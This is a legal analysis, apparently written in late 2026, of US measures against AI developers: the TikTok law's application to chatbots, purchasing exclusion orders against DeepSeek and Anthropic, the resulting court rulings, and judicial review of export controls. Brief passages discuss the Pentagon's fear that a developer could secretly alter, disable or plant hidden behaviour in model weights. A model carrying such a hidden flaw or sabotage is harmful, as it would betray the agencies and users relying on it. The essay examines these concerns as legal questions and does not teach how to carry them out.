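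The government had a second aim, to stop China from secretly altering what Americans see on the app. TikTok argued that this aim was based on content and should trigger strict scrutiny. The Court didn't decide whether it was, or which standard applies when a law has both content-based and content-neutral justifications, because it found that Congress would have passed the Act for the data reason alone. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, was glad that the Court had not endorsed the second aim: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The appeals court in Washington had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found both aims compelling.

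### How far the ruling reaches a chatbot

The data argument against TikTok applies fairly well to AI chatbots. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their employers' code, and pamannai argues that this is far more sensitive than a record of the videos they like. With TikTok, the government had to predict that Beijing would demand data through the parent company. If DeepSeek stores prompts in China, they are already within reach of Chinese law.

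A ban on the DeepSeek app might also burden speech less than a ban on TikTok did. TikTok's users could not find the same videos and audience elsewhere, but DeepSeek's users can get its answers from an American company that runs the published weights, without sending prompts to China.

But the justices emphasised the "inherent narrowness" of their holding and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. They relied on TikTok's enormous scale and on years of failed negotiations over its data. The government would need similar evidence about DeepSeek, whose American audience may be far smaller. A challenger could also raise TikTok's argument that the exemption for review sites makes the Act depend on content. The Court did not decide that question because the exemption is part of the rule that the President would use for other companies, not the rule that names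 TikTok.

If the President's report to Congress relied on Representative Moolenaar's complaint about censored answers, judges would have to decide the question that the Supreme Court avoided. A report that relied only on the flow of prompts to China would be much safer in court. DeepSeek's American users could raise the First Amendment, though DeepSeek itself might not be able to, because the Court noted that the Amendment does not protect a foreign company's speech abroad.

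### Five postponements and a joint venture

The ban took effect on January 19, 2025. The outgoing Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to its successor (McBrien, 2025, *In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws*). TikTok briefly shut itself down in the United States, then returned.

President Trump took office the next day and told the Attorney General not to enforce the Act for 75 days. In his order, *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (Federal Register, 2025), he objected that the deadline had fallen one day before his inauguration and left no time to assess the security risks or negotiate. He did not use the extension Congress had provided, which requires binding agreements for a sale. He also promised that the Justice Department would never penalise companies for what they did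 during the delay, and directed the department to send them letters saying they had not broken the law. The letters mattered because a company that had served all 170 million users faced a theoretical maximum penalty of $850 billion.

Four more orders followed in April, June and September. The last, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), added 120 days and declared that a planned joint venture would be a qualified divestiture. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, a year and three days after the ban took effect. *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, published by the investment firm Silver Lake, lists Silver Lake, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX as the managing investors, with 15 percent each. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the Act's limit.

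The most disputed term concerns the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. ByteDance still owns it and licenses it to the joint venture, which is supposed to retrain it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. The President reasoned in his order that the venture would operate the algorithm and American security partners would monitor it. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in a letter to the venture that the licence is exactly the continuing relationship Congress had prohibited, and said the deal violates "the spirit, if not the letter, of the law" (Markey (2026)). He warned that ByteDance could label a harmful update as an urgent security fix, forcing the venture to install it unchecked or leave users exposed while it reviewed the code. Markey has the better reading of "any operational relationship", but the Act leaves the decision to the President.

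Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors challenged the postponements and the deal in March 2026. They argue that ByteDance still controls the essential parts of the app. The government replies that they filed too late, more than 90 days after the September order, and that shareholders can't sue over a competitor's advantage. In July the appeals court declined to dismiss the case immediately and left those objections to the judges who will hear the full case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The case was still open in November.

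Supporters of executive discretion can argue that the delays kept a popular service running while officials negotiated American control of its data, and that nobody disputed that a sale was commercially impossible within the 270 days Congress had allowed. Critics can respond that the President suspended an Act that large majorities had passed and the Supreme Court had just upheld, then approved terms that the Act appears to forbid. The same facts are a problem for people who want Congress to write a new AI law, because the Act's definitions and deadlines did not bind the President. If the engineers lose because nobody has standing to sue, Congress would need to specify in any future law on AI models who can sue the government for failing to enforce it.

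### Extending the Act to chatbots

Congress has not changed the definition. Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data*, current through Public Law 119-102, still contains the 2024 wording. Other proposals on Chinese technology, including Moolenaar's request for a rule and Senator Scott's bill, would work through the Commerce Department instead.

Congress could pass a short amendment that deletes only the requirements about users sharing and seeing one another's content. The President could then designate DeepSeek's app, but also any Chinese translation tool or photo editor with accounts and a million users. Supporters could cite *House Report 118-417*, which described the danger broadly, as data collection, espionage and propaganda through apps that foreign adversaries control. Congress could instead name DeepSeek in the Act, as it did ByteDance. That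 would be narrower and would give judges a specific record to examine, but Congress would have to pass another law for the next popular Chinese chatbot.

Neither change would cover DeepSeek's weights on a server in Virginia. To cover them, Congress would have to forbid American companies from running a particular model, and it could not rely on the reasoning that saved the TikTok law. The Supreme Court upheld that law because it kept Americans' data from a company under Chinese control, and the Virginia server sends no data to DeepSeek.

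## Bans on government purchase

Federal agencies can keep DeepSeek's weights off their own computers under existing law. Purchasing law applies to AI models more easily than the trade and app laws do, but only where the government is the customer. A government buyer doesn't have to show that anybody exported anything, that a foreigner has an interest in the property, or that users share content with each other. In 2026, officials used purchasing law against DeepSeek and Anthropic.

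### Who can exclude a supplier

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group chaired by a senior budget official, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. An exclusion and removal order goes through these steps:

1. The council studies a supplier or product and recommends an order.
2. The supplier receives notice and has 30 days to object.
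3. The Homeland Security Secretary decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Secretary for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.
4. The official can bar new purchases, require agencies to remove what they already have, or do both.

The same Act added 41 U.S.C. 4713, which lets the head of any executive agency exclude a supplier from that agency's technology purchases without going through the council. An older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, gives the Pentagon a similar power over purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The two laws differ in how they define the danger that justifies an exclusion, and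 the litigation over Anthropic depended largely on that difference.

| | Exclusion and removal order | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security, Defense or intelligence head, after the council's recommendation | Head of any executive agency | Pentagon |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "Any person" | "Any person" | "An adversary" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "manipulate" a product | The same | "Sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system |
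| Known targets | Acronis, DeepSeek | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The Director of National Intelligence issued the first exclusion and removal order in September 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. Switzerland is not a foreign adversary, and the Act doesn't require a supplier to come from one. Draft legislation from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would add a definition of "foreign adversary" to the council's statute and move the council into the Executive Office of the President.

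### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on July 24, 2026, on the council's recommendation. Civilian agencies had to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved product lists and online marketplaces. They also had to remove DeepSeek products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception.

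Most of the risks Mullin cited, as Bot Mutiny describes them, come from using DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, within reach of the country's security services. Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track the user's device. Prompts typed by federal employees or vendors could "produce actionable intelligence" on Americans or government programmes. Mullin also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Only one listed risk concerns the model itself, which he wrote "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

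Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, giving a "compelling justification" such as harm to a critical mission, and to propose other ways of reducing the risk. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, decides each request. In the meantime, Mullin encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic and log possible data leaks.

EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) reports that the public notice appeared on October 20. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before a software company could have learned of the order from the Federal Register and asked an agency to seek an exception for its product. China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was stretching the idea of national security.

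The order excludes national security systems. A law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek's use on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. Several states had acted before that. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. These state bans are easy to apply to an app on an employee's phone, but they do little about a model inside a product that the state buys under another name.

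### Open weights inside other companies' products

The words "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could describe at least four kinds of product:

- a contractor's chatbot that sends every question to DeepSeek's servers;
- an American company's product that runs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's weights in its own data centre;
- a model that another developer trained on DeepSeek's answers;
- ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help and that contains no model at all.

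The chatbot is clearly covered, and all of Mullin's concerns about data apply to it. The downloaded copy is very probably covered too. Mullin refers to "DeepSeek-hosted instances" in his point about accounts, which suggests that his department knew other companies host the model, and the clause on third-party products would add little if it excluded those versions. Taken literally, though, "developed using" fits the programmer's software even better than a product with DeepSeek's model inside. Few agencies could find out whether their suppliers' programmers had ever asked DeepSeek for help, so they have a practical reason to read the phrase as covering only products that contain or call a DeepSeek model.

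The purchasing statute supports an order against a copy of a model even if that copy has no link to China. Its definition of supply-chain risk includes manipulation of a product's design, and a developer could plant a flaw during training, before an American company downloads the weights. IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the particular copy, but under purchasing law the product need only pose a risk to the agency that uses it.

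There is much less evidence for banning such a copy than for banning the app. Mullin's concerns about data and the iPhone app don't apply to the copy, so the remaining concern is hidden behaviour in the weights. CrowdStrike found that R1 produced insecure code, which is a reason for caution, but this would have little effect on an agency that used the model to sort public comments. CISA could consider this difference when deciding on exceptions, though the rule itself treats both uses alike.

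Officials will also struggle to find these copies. Udinmwen reports that third-party implementations are hard to track. But an agency has an advantage over the Commerce Department because it can require suppliers to disclose the models in their products as a condition of the contract. The order also covers only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so an agency could comply by replacing a DeepSeek model with one from Alibaba or Moonshot, even though Chinese law applies equally to those companies.

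### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic began as a disagreement over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

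In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied at a meeting on February 24, 2026, that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk.

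Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended the meeting and described the threat in a court declaration, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth warned that he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, but he did not do so. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the threat undercut the designation, because a company can hardly be both essential and a danger. Both could be true, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but a government that seriously feared sabotage would be unlikely to consider forcing the suspected company to keep supplying its software.

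Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then posted that he was ordering the designation and that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determinations on March 3, relying on both 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, and the Pentagon then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

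#### The arguments

The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during a military operation, that the model could degrade over time, and that a "black box controlled by a hostile party" might contain hidden biases. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

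Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, makes a more general version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that judges should review such decisions but objects to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders planning an operation do need to know that the software will work, but the Pentagon could have met that need by choosing another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

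Anthropic answered that it has no technical means of doing what Michael feared. Once a Claude model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The two limits existed only in the contract. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence in the California case, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

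### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two places on March 9 because challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Its challenge to the section 3252 designation and the two social media posts went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

Lin blocked all three actions on March 26 while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and it could still switch suppliers by lawful means. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

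#### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, which requires an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The government conceded that it had made procedural errors, and its record did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered.

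Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that they had denied it a hearing beforehand. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin concluded that officials who feared sabotage would not have acted this way.

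The judge rejected Anthropic's broad claim that Trump's instruction exceeded his constitutional powers, but Anthropic won its separate claim that most of the agencies that had cut it off on his instruction lacked legal authority to do so.

#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. He held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." A developer that trains its model to refuse certain military tasks could therefore be covered, even if its reasons are principled.

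Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. This is the best response to Anthropic's technical evidence, which concerned models already in use. It doesn't fully answer the point about testing, though a refusal that appeared only in rare battlefield conditions might pass the Pentagon's tests, as it might with any other developer's next model.

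The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Katsas found that he excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. The February 24 ultimatum supports this finding, since Hegseth offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. But in the California case, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed. Signing would not have prevented that, and Lin relied on this inconsistency. The ultimatum is good evidence that Hegseth wanted the contract term, but it does little to show that he feared sabotage.

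Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", so it should mean something deceptive, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being treated as a security threat. Her reading better explains why Congress put those words together. But Congress's use of "any person" in 2018, when an existing law already said "an adversary", supports Katsas's reading.

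#### The position in December 2026

The rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes. The section 3252 designation is void, but the section 4713 exclusion remains in force. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by late November. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive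 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict over motive give the full court good reasons to rehear this one.

The administration is divided over Anthropic. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist on September 3 after Lutnick's comments had raised doubts about it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

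### How a purchasing ban reaches private business

A purchasing ban covers the government's own systems and also binds its contractors. Since late 2023, federal contracts have commonly included a clause that forbids contractors from supplying a product covered by an exclusion order or using it to perform the contract. Contractors must check for new orders, report any banned product they find and put the same terms in their subcontracts. The ban can therefore reach a small firm that has never dealt with the government, through a contract with its largest customer.

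The Pentagon went further with Anthropic by applying its ban to all contracts with defence companies, present and future. Hegseth's post would also have barred those companies from using Claude for work unrelated to defence. Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to impose this "secondary boycott". Section 3252 lets the Pentagon control what goes into national security systems, but not equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally. The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not revive the wider ban.

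Even a lawful ban can affect a contractor's other business. A software company might use Claude to write a program that it sells to both the Air Force and banks. It could keep a separate version for the Air Force, but dropping Claude may be cheaper. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis" because Anthropic's work was already embedded in their products, and that they had no clear guidance. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to the military.

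Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Nobody can test that figure, because Lin's March order blocked most of the measures within a month. The company was preparing to list its shares by June, so the narrower exclusion that survived has not crippled it. The larger effect may be on other developers, who now know that refusing a contract term can lead to a security designation as well as a lost sale. CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) records the industry's unease. CCIA's members include companies that sell to the government, and the association had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

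The DeepSeek order could spread in the same way, but with less commercial damage because DeepSeek sells little to federal agencies. A cloud company can keep offering DeepSeek's weights to private customers as long as it keeps them out of the services it sells to civilian agencies. A smaller software maker that sells a single product to every customer may find it simpler to replace the model for all of them. Neither Mullin's order nor the surviving exclusion of Anthropic stops a company with no government work from using whichever model it likes.

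## How an order can be contested

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts but never sued over the June 12 export letter. That lawsuit would have been harder because the export statute removes most of the usual grounds for suing an agency.

Those grounds come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and accept public comments. It also lets judges set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's legal authority. These provisions apply differently under each law used against AI companies.

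| | Export letter (ECRA) | Foreign investment (CFIUS) | ICTS rule | FCC listing | App law | Purchasing orders (2018 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the order | None | Yes, during the review | Yes, except in an emergency | None required | At least 30 days | Yes, though an agency can delay it in urgent cases |
| Reasons given | Whatever the letter contains | Unclassified concerns | Written and unclassified | Published determination | Public report to Congress | Written, minus secret parts |
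| Access to evidence | None | Unclassified evidence | None by right | None by right | Public report only | As far as security allows |
| Right to reply | Only afterwards, within Commerce | Yes | 30 days | Afterwards, within the FCC | None guaranteed | 30 days |
| Court | District court | D.C. Circuit | District court | Federal appeals court | D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
| Standard | Constitutional claims and clear breaches of the statute | The same for procedure; the President's findings are final | Arbitrary or unlawful | Arbitrary or unlawful | Depends on the claim | Arbitrary, unlawful or lacking support in the record |
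| Who can sue | Recipient, and perhaps its customers | Parties to the deal | Supplier, and perhaps its customers | Companies the listing harms | Operator or users | Excluded supplier |

### The exemption for export controls

Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, officials' functions under ECRA "shall not be subject to" the APA's provisions on public comment or judicial review. The earlier Export Administration Act of 1979 had a similar exemption. The National Academies described that law as the only major export statute to have one.

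A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency acted entirely outside its powers. Courts set a very high bar for the second argument, which the Supreme Court compared to a Hail Mary pass in football in a 2025 case about nuclear waste. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit heard a challenge from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on its export blacklist over allegations of forced labour. The court agreed that ECRA ruled out an ordinary APA claim, so the company had to show that Commerce had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. The company failed to show this.

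Anthropic would have had a better argument than Changji Esquel. ECRA itself requires a public comment process for emerging technologies, so the exemption from the APA does not remove that duty. If Commerce skipped the process, a judge could find a clear breach, though Commerce would reply that its power to impose "interim controls" leaves the duty unclear. Anthropic would also have had to defeat the military-intelligence ground to overturn the whole order.

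Members of Congress tried to get the information that a lawsuit would normally bring out. Their bipartisan June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, asked when officials had first raised their concern with the developer, whether they gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem, whether they had tested rival models against the same standard, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the restriction. A company that receives an ICTS determination would find some of those answers in it.

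A company that ignores an export letter gets a hearing, because ECRA requires one before Commerce can impose a civil penalty. But a wilful violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, so hardly any executive would contest a letter that way.

### *Ralls v. CFIUS*

The leading case on what the government owes a company in a security review involves Ralls, an American corporation owned by Chinese nationals. In 2012 Ralls bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in north-central Oregon, near a Navy training site, and notified CFIUS only after the purchase. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop construction, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies. Ralls had met officials and submitted evidence, but the officials had never told it which facts worried them, so it had to guess what to rebut.

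The district court thought this was enough. According to Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review Are Entitled to Due Process Protections*, the judge found that the balance of interests weighed "overwhelmingly in favor of the government".

The D.C. Circuit reversed in July 2014. The government relied on section 721(e), which bars judicial review of the President's actions and findings. As Morgan Lewis explains, the court held that this text did not bar a constitutional claim about the process before the President's decision. Ralls was not asking the judges to decide whether its wind farms were dangerous. The court also rejected an argument that Ralls had given up its rights by not filing before the purchase, since the rules allowed a company to file afterwards.

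The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without due process of law, and Ralls owned the four companies under Oregon law. *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014) therefore required the government to give it three things:

- notice of the official action;
- access to the unclassified evidence behind it;
- a chance to rebut that evidence.

The government did not have to disclose classified evidence or the President's thinking on sensitive security questions. The President also did not have to hear from Ralls directly, because CFIUS could provide the process on his behalf.

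The D.C. Circuit returned the *Ralls* case to the district court so that the company could see the evidence and respond. The government later produced unclassified documents, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The parties settled in 2015, and Ralls agreed to sell its wind farms. The ruling gives companies a better chance of persuading officials, who still make the decision.

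### Who else could claim the same process

#### A model developer

Anthropic would have had a good claim to what Ralls received. When the letter arrived, it owned two finished models and had contracts with customers, and the order stopped it from selling the models. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

The government could answer that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, a principle the Supreme Court applied to tea imports in 1904. This argument is weaker when an order about foreigners predictably ends sales to Americans too. The government's better argument is urgency. Courts have long let officials act first and hear the owner later, as when Chicago's inspectors seized spoiled poultry from a cold-storage warehouse. Urgency could excuse Commerce for sending the letter without a hearing, but it would not excuse keeping unclassified evidence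 from Anthropic for the next 18 days.

A developer that has not yet released its model is in a worse position to contest an order. JD Supra notes that Ralls had a property interest because it had already completed its purchase, whereas most investors file with CFIUS before completing theirs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) similarly argues that a future licensing law should define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If the law bars sales of a model without approval, a developer waiting for approval has lost little that it already owned.

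#### A customer

Most Fable users would probably lose a due process claim because the government's action affected them only indirectly. Customers have contracts, which are a form of property, but the government did not cancel those contracts. It restricted Anthropic, which then cut off its customers. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew a home's funding, even though they might have to move, because the effect on them was indirect.

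#### A foreign company with no American presence

Foreign organisations that operate abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution. The D.C. Circuit has applied that rule to security designations, but has recognised due process rights for foreign groups with property or an office in the United States. If DeepSeek has neither, it cannot rely on the due process ruling in *Ralls*. An American subsidiary or bank account could change that.

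The purchasing statute and the ICTS rule would still give DeepSeek the same chance to reply as any other supplier. Changji Esquel lost its case, but the case also shows that a Chinese company can be heard in an American court without a constitutional claim.

The ICTS rule lets Commerce withhold unclassified evidence, which *Ralls* does not allow when the company owns property in the United States. A court could strike down a ban on a Chinese developer with an American business for this reason, even if the finding of danger were sound. Commerce could avoid the risk by giving the company the unclassified evidence.

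### *Hikvision v. FCC*

The American subsidiaries of Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese makers of security cameras, sued after the FCC decided in November 2022 to stop authorising their equipment for certain uses. They argued that video cameras were not the kind of communications equipment the Covered List was meant to contain.

The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in April 2024. It reasoned that Congress had ratified the list by passing the Secure Equipment Act in 2021, because Congress knew that the list included the two companies' cameras and told the FCC to stop approving the equipment on it.

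The companies won on a narrower point, the definition of "critical infrastructure". The restriction covered cameras used to guard such infrastructure, and the FCC had read the phrase to include anything connected to sixteen broad sectors of the economy, such as food, agriculture and commercial buildings. That definition could cover many ordinary shops and farms. The court found it implausible that everything connected to these sectors was critical, and sent the definition back to the agency.

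The judges did not question the finding that the cameras were dangerous, but they closely examined the wording that set the ban's scope. A court that reviewed Homeland Security's DeepSeek order the same way would probably uphold the ban on DeepSeek's own service. It might be less willing to uphold the ban on products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" if officials applied that phrase to ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help.

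The FCC's newer listings of foreign-made robots and routers are more open to legal challenge than its listing of Hikvision, because Congress endorsed a list of named companies but has not endorsed listing whole classes of products from every foreign country.

### Legion's lawsuit

On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed the only challenge to the Anthropic letter described in the Harvard Law Review essay. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its software developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the federal district court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction while the case went on. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

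Legion LegalTech's complaint claimed that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion also argued that remote access is not an export and that no export classification covered it. According to Hale's *'Way out of line'* (2026), the complaint alleged that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and acted under threat. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that a company cannot regain ground it loses during a suspension.

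Legion faced serious obstacles:

- Section 4821 probably barred its APA claim, which left the much harder argument that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers.
- It had to trace its injury to the government, although Anthropic had pulled the switch. Here Legion was well placed, since the order covered its Canadian staff directly. An all-American customer would have had to argue that a total shutdown was the predictable result of an order about foreigners, which the facts support.
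- It had not received the letter and could not know what evidence lay behind it.
- Commerce had not invoked IEEPA, so Legion could use that law's exemption for informational materials only through ECRA's emerging-technology provision.

The government had not answered the complaint when Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. Legion then dropped the case, and no judge ruled on any of these points. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the question had been whether an agency could shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

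Anthropic would have been a stronger plaintiff, but it had reasons not to sue. It was negotiating with the officials who could lift the order, and it will need licences and goodwill from Commerce in future. Commenting on Legion's suit, it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Any developer in that position would face the same choice, so the company best able to challenge a letter in court may often choose not to.

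People outside the dispute can also request records. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit ethics group has sued over the government's failure to release information about how it handles advanced models.

### Why short orders escape review

Federal courts can decide only live disputes. If the government withdraws an order during a lawsuit, the case usually becomes moot because there is nothing left for a judge to stop. A customer generally can't prevent this by asking for lost profits, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows suits against the government only for relief other than money.

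Appeals courts have dismissed export cases because circumstances changed during the litigation. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (D.C. Circuit, 2007), a company challenged the State Department's refusal to license its weapons exports. During the appeal, the department told the company it would end the policy, and the court dismissed the appeal and vacated the lower court's judgment. In 2020, the Second Circuit dismissed a law firm's free-speech challenge to arms-export licensing because the firm no longer faced a risk of injury.

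One of the two exceptions to mootness covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The order must be too short to litigate fully, and the same plaintiff must have a reasonable prospect of facing it again. CFIUS's interim order against Ralls lasted 57 days before the President replaced it, and the D.C. Circuit held that this was too short for a case to reach the Supreme Court. The Anthropic order lasted 18 days, so it would easily pass the first part. The second part is harder for a customer, which would have to show that Commerce was likely to restrict another model the customer relied on.

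The other exception stops a defendant from ending a case by pausing its conduct. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took an American off its No Fly List and promised not to put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because that promise did not show that the government would not do the same thing again. Legion could have cited *Fikre*, and Kessler's testimony in July that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" would have helped. But winning would have cost money, and Legion had already recovered everything a win could have restored.

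### Free speech

The First Amendment matters more than usual here because section 4821 does not block constitutional claims. One such claim is retaliation, which requires no theory about AI. If officials sent the letter to punish Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, that would be unlawful retaliation, as Judge Lin found in the supply-chain case. Just Security noted speculation about this motive in June, but that is not evidence of it, and Sacks's account of a jailbreak gives a different one. The broader claim is that the model or its output is speech.

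#### Code

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held that his source code was speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed. The panel's opinion was later withdrawn, so it isn't binding precedent, but the Sixth Circuit reached the same conclusion about source code in 2000. The argument for treating source code as speech is that programmers read it and learn from it. The government replies that code also does things, and courts have generally allowed it to regulate what code does under intermediate scrutiny, the test that the TikTok law passed.

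#### Weights

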